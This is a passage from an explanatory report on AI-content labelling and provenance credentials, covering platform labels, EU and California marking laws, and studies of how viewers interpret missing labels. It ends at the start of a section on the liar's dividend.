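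Meta had based its AI label on standard signals that editing tools write into files. The signals correctly recorded that someone had used an AI feature, but Meta applied the label to the whole picture after any such use. Photographers whose tools recorded their edits got the label, while someone posting a fully synthetic image could avoid it by removing the metadata. This gave photographers a reason to remove their metadata too, even though the system was meant to encourage provenance records.

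Meta changed the label to "AI info" in July 2024. That September it announced a second change, moving the label into a menu for pictures that AI had only edited. PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) described this as less penalising for photographers who had used AI to adjust a real photo. The change calmed the complaints, but few viewers open the menu, so few see the label.

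Two years later, in September 2026, gen-ai.news' *Instagram's AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026) reported that users were again seeing Instagram's AI label on photos edited with ordinary tools, such as Canva's background remover, while some AI images had no label. These were individual complaints, so they don't show how common these errors are. YPulse's *Creators are stressed about incorrect AI content labels* (2026) described similar worries on TikTok, YouTube and Substack, where creators who avoid AI regard a wrong label as a "scarlet letter".

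A creator hurt by a wrong AI label complains loudly, but the many viewers mildly misled by a missing label usually never find out. A platform that responds mainly to complaints will therefore prefer missing some AI content to wrongly labeling someone's work, which may help explain the low scores in the audits.

### What the platforms have committed to

TikTok has moved closest to C2PA. It joined the steering committee in July 2026, and C2PA (2026) said TikTok had labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated. That total combines content credentials, invisible watermarks and labels that creators added themselves, so the number that came from credentials could be small. It also excludes AI items that TikTok missed. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* has a similar limitation because it counts only labelled posts where users have seen or clicked on the label. Neither count shows what share of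 AI content gets a label, which the independent audits try to measure.

Twitter belonged to C2PA until Elon Musk bought the company and renamed it X, according to The Washington Post. X is now testing automated labels that explain why it flagged a post and how the creator seems to have used AI. Hutchinson reports that X hopes creators will dispute wrong labels in enough detail to help train the system. The explanations should make wrong labels easier to correct, but X's classifier can give only a probability. With a valid manifest from a trusted signer, a platform can learn which tool made the file.

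Instagram announced the toughest rule on 2 December 2026, requiring creators to label AI images, video and audio that people could mistake for real recordings. In 2024 it had required this for video and audio but not for images. Instagram will stop recommending unlabelled posts that it detects and may restrict accounts that repeatedly break the rule. A related change requires profiles that feature an AI-generated person to say so or lose recommendations, although Instagram had presented a similar label in May as having no effect on reach, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label*.

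The rule exempts minor edits and obviously stylised work, which should prevent some of the complaints of 2024. *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels* (Sunnetci, 2026) reports that a label will not itself reduce a post's visibility. Creators can appeal a wrong verdict. Instagram also warns people before they publish a file that contains signs of AI use, so they can add the label themselves.

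The rule's effect on other creators depends on how often Instagram detects unlabelled AI posts. Suppose it detects 14 per cent, the share of images it labelled in Indicator's March test, and recommendations bring 80 per cent of a post's views. Creators who don't label a post then lose about 11 per cent of its views on average. If viewers' dislike of AI labels would reduce views by more than that, not labelling is the better choice. At a detection rate of 67 per cent, the average loss would be 54 per cent, and labelling would nearly always be better.

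Indicator left the marks in place, so creators who remove them would face a detection rate below 14 per cent. Instagram also restores a post's eligibility once its creator adds the label, so being caught once may do the creator little harm. Restrictions on whole accounts are a stronger deterrent for people who post often. Instagram acknowledges that its systems cannot identify every AI post, and Harrison Dupré doubts that Meta will enforce the rule effectively.

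### Capture credentials on platforms

The audits measured whether platforms recognise AI marks. None included a picture from a signing camera, so their scores don't measure how platforms treat capture credentials. The Post's finding that all eight platforms removed OpenAI's manifest is the most relevant, because routine processing would probably remove a camera's manifest too.

Platforms differ in how they display credentials, even for AI images. In February 2026, Young and colleagues posted an image from Microsoft Designer, with content credentials attached, to several platforms. LinkedIn showed the "cr" pin automatically. On Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, their screenshots show labels that appeared after the uploader had chosen to declare AI use. An uploader's declaration can reveal that a picture is synthetic, but it is much weaker evidence that a picture is real, since a forger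 can declare a fake to be real.

At the end of 2025, Instagram head Adam Mosseri wrote that platforms would get worse at spotting AI content as the models improved, and that fingerprinting real media would be more practical than fingerprinting fake media. He suggested that camera makers sign pictures at capture. His argument is sound for detection by appearance, because better models leave fewer flaws to find, while a signature does not depend on how the picture looks.

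AiSeek's *Instagram will require disclosure of realistic AI‑generated images and videos* (2026) describes Instagram's new "Captured with a camera" label as identifying content that Instagram has verified as coming from a camera, including pictures with minor edits. The IPTC found in March that Instagram did not seem to read C2PA manifests, so Instagram must either have started reading them since or rely on other evidence. YouTube introduced a label with the same wording in October 2024 for videos whose C2PA record shows that they came from a camera without changes to the picture or sound. The label appears in the video's expanded description, as YouTube's AI disclosures do.

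A platform that shows this kind of label risks vouching for a fake. If Instagram had accepted the Nikon camera's signature on Horshack's AI image of a dog flying an airliner, it would have told viewers that a camera had captured the image. Platforms therefore need to check for revoked certificates on upload, and ideally again later, because a stolen key may not be discovered until after the picture has spread.

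Platforms that already read manifests to find AI marks should be able to add capture labels at lower cost. In the earlier model, showing credentials costs a platform 5 and is worthwhile once a quarter of uploads are signed. If reading manifests accounts for 4 of that 5, the remaining cost for these platforms is only 1, and the threshold falls to 5 per cent of uploads. Signing devices still produce well under 1 per cent of new photos, so reaching even this lower threshold would require a large phone maker to start signing by default.

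## What the law requires of AI companies, platforms and device makers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union and California have required AI companies to mark what their systems make. California's law also applies to large platforms from 1 January 2027 and to makers of new cameras and phones from 1 January 2028, so of the two laws, only California's could increase the coverage of capture credentials. Neither law requires anyone to treat an unmarked file as suspect.

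### The European Union's marking rule

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way. Deployers, the organisations that use AI systems in their work, must tell people when they publish a deepfake or certain AI-written text on matters of public interest. The Act does not prescribe a marking technique. Its recital on marking, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 853 (Wicks)* (2025) quotes, lists watermarks, metadata, cryptographic methods, logging and fingerprints as options, and says they should be reliable and robust "as far as this is technically feasible".

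The marking rule has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Cobalt, an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. The full rule is therefore only days old, and it is too early to judge its enforcement. A large stock of AI images, audio and video from before 2 August will also keep circulating lawfully without a mark.

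The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, and for a large company the higher figure applies. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion. A fine that large should outweigh the revenue a company might lose by marking its output when a rival does not, provided that regulators catch the rival too.

Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) describes several exceptions in the European Commission's final guidelines, published on 20 July. Providers need not mark grammar corrections, translations, or output that stays inside a closed business system with safeguards against misuse. Open-source systems are not exempt.

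The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice on 10 June to explain how companies can comply. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of national representatives, concluded that no single technique is robust, reliable, interoperable and effective all at once. Under the Code, providers should therefore generally use both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark, and offer detection tools, usually free. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make watermark detection interoperable. This could help ordinary viewers more than anything else in the Code, since someone checking a picture today may have to try both Google's tool for SynthID and Meta's for Content Seal.

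Signing the Code doesn't protect a company from investigation. A company that doesn't sign has to show that its own measures are adequate, and Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act* (2026) notes that national authorities will assess those measures individually. By August, 82 organisations had signed the section for providers, according to Indicator.

Article 50 does not require social networks to keep the marks on files their users upload, or camera makers to sign genuine photos. It should increase the share of AI output that is marked when created, but not the share of genuine photos that are signed. The Code's watermark gives the mark on AI output a chance of surviving upload.

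### California's rule for AI companies

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024 as SB 942. A second law, AB 853, postponed its start from January to August 2026 and extended it to platforms, device makers and sites that host AI models. A third, SB 1000, rewrote the rules for AI companies on 30 September 2026 and took effect the same day.

Under the text of SB 1000 published by CalMatters (2026), an AI company must hide a disclosure in every image, video or sound file its system creates or substantially alters, as far as technically feasible. The disclosure gives the company's name, the system and its version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the file. It must be extremely hard to remove and compatible with widely recognised industry standards.

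Few techniques meet both of those last conditions. A C2PA manifest follows a recognised standard, but anyone can remove it. A company's own watermark is harder to remove, but a court might not accept it as an industry standard. Using both is the safest course, and the EU Code asks for it. In the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, the chairs of the working group that drafted the Code's marking rules describe the European and Californian provisions as aligned. One difference is that California's marking rule does not cover text.

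SB 1000 also extended the law from AI systems with more than a million monthly users to any system that the public in California can use. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) notes that companies no longer have to offer users a visible label. They still have to provide a free tool for checking files, but they can now send users to another company's tool if it meets the law's requirements. A small company could therefore adopt a shared watermark and rely on its shared detector, which strengthens the network effect behind systems such as SynthID.

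Compliance was poor at the start. All thirteen companies that Indicator and WITNESS examined in August exceeded the million-user threshold then in force, so the seven without a dedicated public detector were apparently breaking the law. Google has since opened its detector to the public, so fewer companies are probably in breach now. It is harder to find out how many companies mark their output at all, because outsiders can detect a watermark only with a tool that reads it. The 82 signatories to the EU Code have only promised to do so.

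California's penalties are much smaller than Europe's. A violation costs $5,000 and each day counts as a new one, so a year of noncompliance costs about $1.8 million. A large AI company could easily pay that, but the total would be far higher if a court counted every unmarked file separately.

### What platforms must do from January 2027

The platform rules cover social networks, file-sharing sites, search engines and mass-messaging services with more than 2 million monthly users. California amended them on 30 September through AB 2713, and GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) reproduces the final text. A platform must detect provenance data in the content it distributes and show "clearly and conspicuously" whether the data identifies the content as AI-made or as captured by a device. It must also let users inspect the data and, as far as is technically feasible, must not knowingly strip the data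 or a digital signature.

These rules will make some current practices hard to defend. LinkedIn, for example, removes manifests from the copies it serves, and YouTube puts labels in a description that viewers have to open.

The ban on stripping provenance data has limited value because a manifest copied onto a resized picture fails validation, and the law does not require the platform to sign the new copy. Viewers would benefit more if the platform validated each file when it was uploaded and showed them the result.

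Users may also have to rely on the platform's interpretation of the provenance data. AB 853 would have allowed a platform to meet the inspection requirement by letting users download the picture with its data attached. AB 2713 replaced that option with a download of the data in a format that people cannot easily attach to other content. This makes it harder to move a genuine record onto a fake, but the download no longer includes a file that an independent validator can check.

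News sites fall outside the definition of a platform, so the rules don't address the loss of metadata that Metawatch found on 89.3 per cent of news images. A draft from May 2025 included web browsers and advertising networks, but the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) omits both. The omission of browsers is significant because their makers did much to push websites towards HTTPS.

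### The "widely adopted" condition

A platform can ignore any provenance data that does not comply or interoperate with "widely adopted specifications" from an established standards-setting body. SB 1000 put much the same condition in the definition of provenance data. Neither law defines "widely adopted" or names a standard.

C2PA would probably qualify. More than 400 organisations belong to it, the largest AI image generators use it, and the Senate committee's analysis of AB 853 describes it as the industry's effort to certify where media come from. A platform seeking to avoid the duty could still point out that in November Metawatch found C2PA manifests on only 0.54 per cent of the news images it sampled. The IPTC's field for marking AI images in ordinary metadata also has a good claim to qualify, so a platform that read only one of the two formats would be taking a legal risk.

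The condition that a format be widely adopted is reasonable from a platform's point of view. Without it, platforms would have to read every format anyone invented, including those invented by forgers. But the rule helps a standard only after the standard has spread. In the model of device makers and platforms, a format on 5 per cent of uploads is worth 1 to a platform and costs 5 to support, so the platform won't support it voluntarily. The law wouldn't require it to, because a format at 5 per cent is hardly widely adopted. The rule could therefore push C2PA past critical mass while a better new format remains below it.

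Apple Reference Image almost certainly fails the condition currently. Apple, which is not a standards-setting body, designed the format itself, and only Apple's latest operating systems can display it. From January, a platform could legally strip Apple's signature from a photo, but it would have to preserve a C2PA manifest from a Pixel where feasible. Apple could meet the condition by giving its format to a standards body and waiting for others to adopt it. Interoperable data also qualifies, so Apple could meet the condition sooner by exporting reference images with a C2PA manifest.

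### What device makers must do from January 2028

AB 853 requires makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders to embed a hidden disclosure by default in what their devices capture. It applies to devices "first produced for sale in the state" on or after 1 January 2028. Opt-in signing, such as Apple's Reference mode, would not meet this requirement on its own.

The disclosure need only contain the maker's name, the device's name and version, and the date and time. It need not include the owner's name or location, which matters to people who would be in danger if identified. AB 853 also does not explicitly require a signature or tamper protection like that required of AI companies. Cameras already write most of the required details into Exif metadata, a long-established industry format. A maker could argue that Exif satisfies the law, in which case the 2028 rule would not increase coverage.

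The law's history suggests that legislators wanted more than data that anyone can edit. The Senate committee's analysis describes the aim as a "paper trail of authenticity", which such data would not provide. However, an earlier draft would have required device makers to open secure, hardware-based provenance capture to other companies' apps, and the final law dropped that requirement. Makers need only comply as far as is technically feasible and consistent with widely adopted specifications, so their obligations will depend heavily on which specification the courts apply.

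"First produced" is ambiguous too. If it refers to models, a maker could keep selling a 2027 phone for years without changing it. Suppose this reading is correct, makers choose to sign every photo on new models worldwide, and older models make up half of sales in 2028 and none afterwards. If owners replace a quarter of all phones each year, 12.5 per cent of phones would sign photos by the end of 2028, 37.5 per cent by the end of 2029 and 87.5 per cent by the end of 2031. Signing would not pass the 88.9 per cent threshold from the picture editor's example until early 2032. If half of credentials were still lost in transit, coverage would be about 44 per cent.

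California's rules come in a sensible order, since platforms will have to show credentials a year before device makers have to produce them. Device makers can also count on the display continuing, because the law requires it. The benefit to them depends on platforms offering the same display outside California.

The table shows which part of the system each duty could improve.

| Duty | Start | What it could raise | What it misses |
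|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies mark output (EU and California) | August 2026, or December for older systems in the EU | Share of AI files that begin with a mark | Files that people make with unmarked private models |
| AI companies offer a free detector (California and the EU Code) | August 2026 | Number of people who can read a mark | Marks from companies with other detectors |
| Platforms keep and show provenance data (California) | January 2027 | Survival and display of AI marks and capture credentials | News sites, browsers and formats outside the accepted standards |
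| Hosting sites refuse models that don't mark (California) | January 2027 | Share of downloadable models that mark | Copies that people already have |
| Devices embed a disclosure by default (California) | January 2028 | Share of genuine photos with a record | Older devices, and possibly any need for a signature |

### Models that anyone can run

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can run it on their own computer. Neither law exempts such models. A recital in the AI Act suggests building marking into the model itself, which would help companies that build products on it to comply. But software often adds the mark in a separate step after the model has made the picture, and a user with the code can delete that step. A mark built into the weights is harder to remove, although a determined user can weaken it by retraining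 the model.

From January 2027, California bars sites that offer AI models for download from knowingly providing one that doesn't place the required disclosures in its output. Sites that host huge numbers of models may not know which ones comply, and a site outside California's reach can ignore the rule. Each day counts as a new violation for AI companies, platforms and device makers, but that provision doesn't list hosting sites, so a site's penalty could be as little as $5,000 per model.

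Under SB 1000, if an AI company learns that an identifiable licensee has altered its system so that it no longer complies, the company has 72 hours to end the licence or send the licensee a notice. The licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and to report back. This could work between businesses with a contract, but it is of little use against an anonymous person who downloaded the weights. The law does not require the developer to look for such people.

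How much marking rules help a picture editor depends on where deceivers get their images. Suppose 100 of the same 1,000 photos are AI-made fakes, and 40 of those come from private models that leave no mark. If 90 per cent of the other 60 arrive with a readable mark, 46 fakes remain among 946 unmarked photos, and the chance that an unmarked photo is fake falls from 10 to 4.9 per cent. If the law drove deceivers away from commercial tools, so that 80 of the fakes came from private models, the chance would be 8.4 per cent, nearly as high as if nobody marked anything. Marking rules would still identify ordinary AI content, but they would do much less to expose deliberate fakes.

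### China, South Korea and the United Kingdom

China's labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, put more responsibility on platforms than the EU does. AI services must add visible labels to certain kinds of content and a hidden label to the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label and tell viewers when content is AI-generated. If there is no hidden label but the uploader has declared the content to be AI-made, the platform describes it as possibly AI-generated. If there is no declaration either, but the platform finds other signs of AI, it describes the content as suspected to be AI-generated. The measures also ban maliciously removing or forging labels and supplying tools for doing so. A draft of California's AB 853 contained a ban on removal tools, but the enacted law does not.

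South Korea's AI Basic Act has required labels on generative AI output since 22 January 2026, though the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. The United Kingdom has no equivalent marking duty, according to Faegre Drinker.

### Threats to California's law

No federal statute overrides California's rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main federal attempts to displace state AI laws up to late November. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge such laws in court, the White House published a legislative framework in March, and the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement in July. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can pre-empt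 state law.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would block states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. These areas don't include marking AI output, so the bill would probably not affect California's rules. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, now wants to let states keep laws that are more protective than the federal one.

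A court case over another California law could matter more. xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, sued to block AB 2013, which requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. The company considers this forced speech, contrary to the First Amendment, and a forced disclosure of trade secrets (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that the lower court used an intermediate standard of review, under which the state needs a valid interest in the information. California is asking for a more lenient standard on appeal. The appeal court's choice could decide how easily an AI company can challenge a marking rule, since such a rule also compels a company to make a statement. A rule that requires only a statement that a file came from a particular AI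 system would be easier to defend than one that requires a summary of training data, because the statement reveals no obvious trade secret.

### Whether any law makes unmarked content suspect

Laws in the EU, California and China impose consequences when a file carries a mark or shows signs of AI, but none imposes a penalty or a warning just because a file has no provenance record. Even China's "suspected" label applies only if the platform has found some trace of AI. By contrast, US proposals on caller identification would presume that certain unsigned calls are unlawful.

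AB 2713 comes closest, because it requires platforms to tell users whether provenance data is attached to a piece of content. A platform could read this as requiring a notice such as "no provenance data" wherever there is none. If pictures on social networks carried credentials as rarely as the news images in Metawatch's November sample, the notice would appear on about 199 pictures in 200. It would be accurate, but viewers would learn almost nothing from it about whether a picture was real.

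## How viewers read a missing label

Where coverage is high enough, a missing credential is strong evidence of a fake, but that evidence protects viewers only if they notice the credential is missing and draw the right conclusion. Experiments by economists and security researchers, begun long before content credentials existed, suggest that most people read too little into silence and missing signs.

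### Silence in the laboratory

Unravelling works only if the audience treats silence as bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple game. A sender with private information chooses whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then has to act. A receiver who thought the game through would assume that a silent sender was hiding bad news. Senders behaved much as the theory predicts, disclosing good news and withholding bad news, but many receivers were not sceptical enough of silent senders.

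The researchers also asked players what they expected of each other. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they thought receivers would act, and their expectations were accurate on average. Senders who withheld information were therefore often right to think that it would work. Someone who posts a fake without a credential is likewise counting on viewers not to be suspicious of the missing label.

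Trusting receivers can stop unravelling early. Take again the five sources whose pictures are genuine 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 per cent of the time, and who can prove their figures for free. If every editor reasons correctly, only the worst source stays silent. Suppose instead that three editors in five assume a silent source is average, with 60 per cent of its pictures genuine, while the other two reason correctly. The source at 40 now does better by staying silent, because silence earns it an average rating of 48.

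Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism among receivers who did not get repeated feedback. On a social network, someone who scrolls past an unsigned photo almost never learns whether it was fake. A picture editor gets more feedback, since photographers and readers complain about mistakes, and so is more likely to learn what a missing credential means. The game was also easier than real life because every sender had something to disclose, whereas most people who post photos have no signing device.

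### Missing padlocks and badges

Security researchers have studied a closer parallel, in which a familiar sign of safety disappears from a web page. For *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007), Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues asked 67 customers of one bank to do online banking in a Harvard classroom. The connection stayed secure throughout, but the researchers' software made it look less safe with each login.

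The researchers first removed the signs of HTTPS, the padlock and the "https" in the address bar. At the next login they replaced the picture each customer had chosen to recognise the bank's real site with a misspelt maintenance notice. Finally they showed a full-page browser warning that advised people not to continue. The table leaves out participants whose behaviour the researchers could not confirm.

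| What changed | Entered their password | Held back |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of HTTPS removed | 63 of 63 | 0 |
| Customer's chosen picture removed | 58 of 60 | 2 |
| Full-page warning shown | 30 of 57 | 27 |

The bank had repeatedly told its customers not to log in if their picture was missing, but 23 of the 25 participants using their own accounts logged in without it. The other participants played a role with a test account, so they had less reason to be careful. At the warning page, 14 of 22 participants using their own accounts stopped, compared with 13 of 35 role players.

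Nearly all the participants were students, and three people refused to take part because they were worried about their banking data, so the study may have missed some of the most careful customers. Everyone also saw the clues in the same order, so earlier clues may already have made some of those who stopped at the warning page suspicious. But these limitations don't easily explain why nobody held back when the padlock disappeared. One participant ignored the warning after seeing the right picture again on the next page, which suggests that a reassuring sign can outweigh an alarming one.

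*The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) tested the effect of a missing sign on a much larger scale. Some websites pay extra for an extended-validation certificate, which requires an authority to check the legal identity of the company behind the site. Browsers used to show that company's name beside the address as a badge. If people relied on the badge, a perfect copy of a bank's site would make them uneasy because it lacked one.

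For two weeks in January 2019, Chrome hid the badge from 1 per cent of users and kept it for a comparison group of the same size, with millions of browsers in each group. People without the badge submitted forms on 43.49 per cent of visits to the sites concerned, against 43.45 per cent with it. People without it were also no less likely to let Chrome fill in their credit card details, and no more likely to leave. The clear difference was that people who saw the badge clicked on it more, and the researchers suspect that many of those clicks were accidents.

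One of the 20 most visited sites with such certificates was a possible exception. People who could not see the badge visited it about 14 times each, compared with 19 for those who could. The researchers could not adjust this figure for how much each person browsed. They also tested only sites that looked normal in every other way, so a missing badge might still matter to someone who already has doubts.

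In surveys of more than 1,200 people in the United States and Britain, the same team showed login pages for PayPal or the bank HSBC with the wrong country code in the badge, such as Russia's or Brazil's. At most 8 per cent of Americans and 5 per cent of Britons in any group mentioned the code when explaining how they felt about logging in.

A missing label is harder to notice on a photograph than on a web page. The bank's customers had seen their chosen picture at earlier logins, so they had reason to expect it. Hardly any photo on a social network carries a visible credential, and a viewer who has never seen one won't notice when it is missing.

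### Why browsers began to warn about absence

*Marking HTTP As Non-Secure*, a proposal by Chrome's security team, cites the bank study as evidence that people do not generally notice a missing sign. It points out that browsers at the time warned about a faulty secure connection but, oddly, not about a page with no security at all. The team wanted browsers to label the unprotected page.

Emily Schechter (2016), announcing Chrome's first labels for unencrypted pages in *Moving Towards a More Secure Web*, noted that users also become blind to warnings they see too often. A browser maker therefore has to wait until unencrypted pages are rare enough for people to take the warning seriously. Under the illustrative thresholds in Chromium's proposal, browsers could mark unencrypted pages as dubious once more than 65 per cent of use was secure, mark them as non-secure above 75 per cent, and stop marking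 secure pages above 85 per cent.

Chrome then began to remove the signs that marked pages as secure. According to Chromium Blog's *Evolving Chrome's security indicators* (2018), users should be able to expect a safe web by default, so a missing label would now mean that a page was secure. Previously it had meant that the page was not secure. The padlock stayed for some years, but Bitdefender's *Chrome to drop familiar lock icon* reported Google's finding in 2021 that only 11 per cent of Chrome users knew exactly what it meant.

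The same thresholds would be much too low for photographs, because a missing credential, unlike missing encryption, is not a danger in itself. If 10 per cent of pictures are fake and 75 per cent of genuine ones have credentials, a warning on every unsigned picture would appear on 325 in 1,000, and 225 of those would be genuine. The warning would be wrong about seven times in ten, and people would see it on about a third of pictures, often enough to stop noticing it.

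### When only some items carry a warning

AI labels raise a different problem, because platforms put them on some AI content and miss the rest. In 2020 Gordon Pennycook and colleagues described an "implied truth effect", in which putting false-news warnings on some items makes people trust the unlabelled ones more, apparently because they assume those have passed a fact check. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews such research and notes that the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

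The equivalent for AI images would be an implied authenticity effect, in which people who see AI labels on some pictures become more confident that the rest are real. *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, examines this in a pre-registered survey experiment.

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two survey experiments in which 11,044 people judged political news posts. Labels made AI images seem less authentic, as intended, but partial labelling also made unlabelled content seem more authentic. People were also less willing to believe and share a labelled post, even when its claim was true.

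It is reasonable to trust unlabelled pictures slightly more when a platform labels some fakes. If 100 photos in 1,000 are AI fakes and the platform labels 14 of them, the rate at which Instagram labelled images in Indicator's March test, 86 fakes remain among the 986 unlabelled photos. The chance that an unlabelled photo is genuine therefore rises from 90 to 91.3 per cent. Taking a missing label as proof that a photo is genuine would still be a serious mistake. The experiments show that trust in unlabelled pictures rises, but that alone doesn't prove that people are irrational.

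For *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues surveyed 1,354 people about news posts that combined true or false claims with human-made or AI-generated images. AI labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI images. But the labels also made people more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, and more hesitant to believe true claims beside a labelled AI image. The team calls this overreliance on labels.

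An AI label describes how a picture was made, so its absence is no evidence that the caption is true. A real photo of an old flood, posted with a false date, would carry no label even if the platform caught every AI image. Viewers who took the missing label as a sign of accuracy would then be more likely to believe the date. Better detection cannot solve this problem, and capture credentials can solve it only if the viewer checks the time of capture.

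People tend to overlook a missing sign of authenticity, and they treat a missing warning as mild approval. Both habits help a deceiver who posts a file with no provenance record.

How people read a label also depends on what other content they think they are seeing. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, who showed people identical Airbnb profiles, all written by humans, and attributed some to AI. This lowered trust only when people believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI writing. An experiment on missing credentials therefore needs to show a realistic mixture, or it may miss the effect.

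### Experiments with content credentials

Few researchers have tested credentials themselves. Trattner, Forstner and colleagues (2026), in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries*, identify only one earlier peer-reviewed study, by Feng and colleagues (2023). According to Trattner's team, that study put provenance labels on social media posts and found that they helped people detect manipulative content but also reduced trust in credible sources. The loss of trust is an early sign that credentials can cast doubt on honest material.

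The BBC also ran trials on its own site. In one, 83 per cent of participants trusted the content more with credentials, and 96 per cent found the credentials useful. The trials were not peer reviewed and covered a single, widely trusted broadcaster.

Trattner's team ran a larger experiment in October and November 2024 with 6,114 adults, about 2,000 each from the United States, Britain and Norway. Each person saw six previews of news articles, three from an outlet with high public trust, such as the BBC, and three from one with low trust, such as The Sun. The researchers randomly assigned each set of three to one of four levels of labelling. People then rated the outlet and its pictures on seven-point scales. The table gives the gain in points over previews without a label.

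| Label | What it showed | Trust in the outlet | Credibility of the images | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logo only | The content credentials badge | +0.13 | +0.09 | +0.37 |
| Source | Also the photographer, date and place | +0.29 | +0.54 | +1.51 |
| Full | Also how someone had verified the image, and its edits | +0.50 | +0.77 | +2.01 |

Most of the gain in trust came from the detail in the label. The logo alone did little, and in the United States it did not raise trust at all. The full label raised trust by half a point, which is modest, but the gap between the high-trust and low-trust outlets was only about one point. Less trusted outlets gained slightly more. Age, sex and political views made no measurable difference to the effect.

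The gains would probably be smaller in practice. Trattner and colleagues displayed the labels prominently, which they say probably made the labels seem more effective. News organisations that have tried credentials have preferred small labels that do not clutter the page, closer to the logo that had almost no effect. Most of the articles dealt with business and finance, where readers have little reason to doubt a picture.

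The labels raised trust even though some of their contents were invented. When the researchers could not find a detail about a picture, they made one up, and they used the same placeholder text for the edits. This sensibly kept the previews consistent, but it means people were responding to the appearance of a full record. They would presumably have trusted a forged credential with the same details just as much.

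The experiment also could not show whether credentials help people tell real pictures from fakes, because all the pictures were genuine. Nor did anyone have to decide whether one unsigned picture among signed ones was suspicious. Many participants saw one set of previews with labels and another without, but each set came from a different outlet, and people rated outlets and sets of images, not individual pictures. The researchers have shared their data, so it might be possible to check whether people who saw labelled previews first were harsher on the unlabelled ones that followed.

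No published experiment seems to have tested the most relevant case, in which people judge signed genuine pictures alongside unsigned pictures, some genuine and some fake. A researcher could show different groups the same fakes while varying coverage, the share of genuine pictures that carry a credential. If 1 picture in 10 were fake, an unsigned picture would have an 11 per cent chance of being fake at 10 per cent coverage, 18 per cent at 50 per cent and 69 per cent at 95 per cent. Comparing viewers' estimates with these figures would show whether they adjust to coverage, and telling some groups the truth after each picture would show whether feedback helps.

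### What a display would need

The browser studies suggest that a missing label will not warn viewers, however high coverage becomes, so the display would have to state that a credential is missing. Thompson and colleagues recommend active, negative signs, such as full-page warnings, over passive signs of approval in the address bar. A social network could hardly interrupt people before every unsigned photo, but it could interrupt them only when they share one.

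A notice would also have to be rare and usually justified, which limits where a platform can use it. Suppose a news agency promises to sign everything its official account posts, and 99 per cent of its genuine pictures arrive with valid credentials. If hackers post 1 in 100 of the account's pictures, all without credentials, the notice would appear on about 20 pictures in 1,000, and about half of those would be fake. The platform could word the notice "This agency normally signs its pictures, and this one is unsigned." Viewers could then compare the picture with the agency's usual practice, without having to know how common credentials are elsewhere.

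The label's wording would need testing too. In their survey of earlier work, Höltervennhoff and colleagues report that people correctly connect the phrase "AI generated" with AI, but take "manipulated" to mean that somebody intended to mislead them. A word such as "unverified" might also suggest falsehood, even though it would mean only that a record is missing. Trattner and colleagues leave open whether a label should turn red when all the metadata is missing. At present that would be a bad idea, since almost every photo would have a red label.

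Using such a notice too early would make viewers suspect genuine pictures. If a platform put it on every unsigned photo at 50 per cent coverage, viewers who acted on it would reject four or five genuine pictures for every fake.

Many people already doubt real photos without prompting. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency photo or a matching AI image, and some versions included a credit or an AI label. Many people thought the real photo was AI-made. Those who believed an image was AI-made rated the outlet's quality about 10 percentage points lower, and their interest in its newsletter was lower by a similar margin, even when the photo was real. People who distrust an outlet may also be quicker to call its photos fake, so the belief may not have caused the whole difference. The labels reduced the difference slightly but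 did little to correct mistaken beliefs about where the images came from.

General warnings can deepen this doubt. Höltervennhoff's team cites two studies in which warnings about deepfake videos made people more sceptical of everything they watched, real or fake, because they could not tell them apart. It also cites work by Hoes and colleagues on three ways of countering misinformation, all of which reduced belief in false claims but also made people more suspicious of accurate ones. Young and colleagues want companies to agree on how to display provenance and to teach the public about it, partly so that authentic media without a record is not discredited. They also want C2PA to base its display standards on user research, most of which has not yet been done.

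## The liar's dividend

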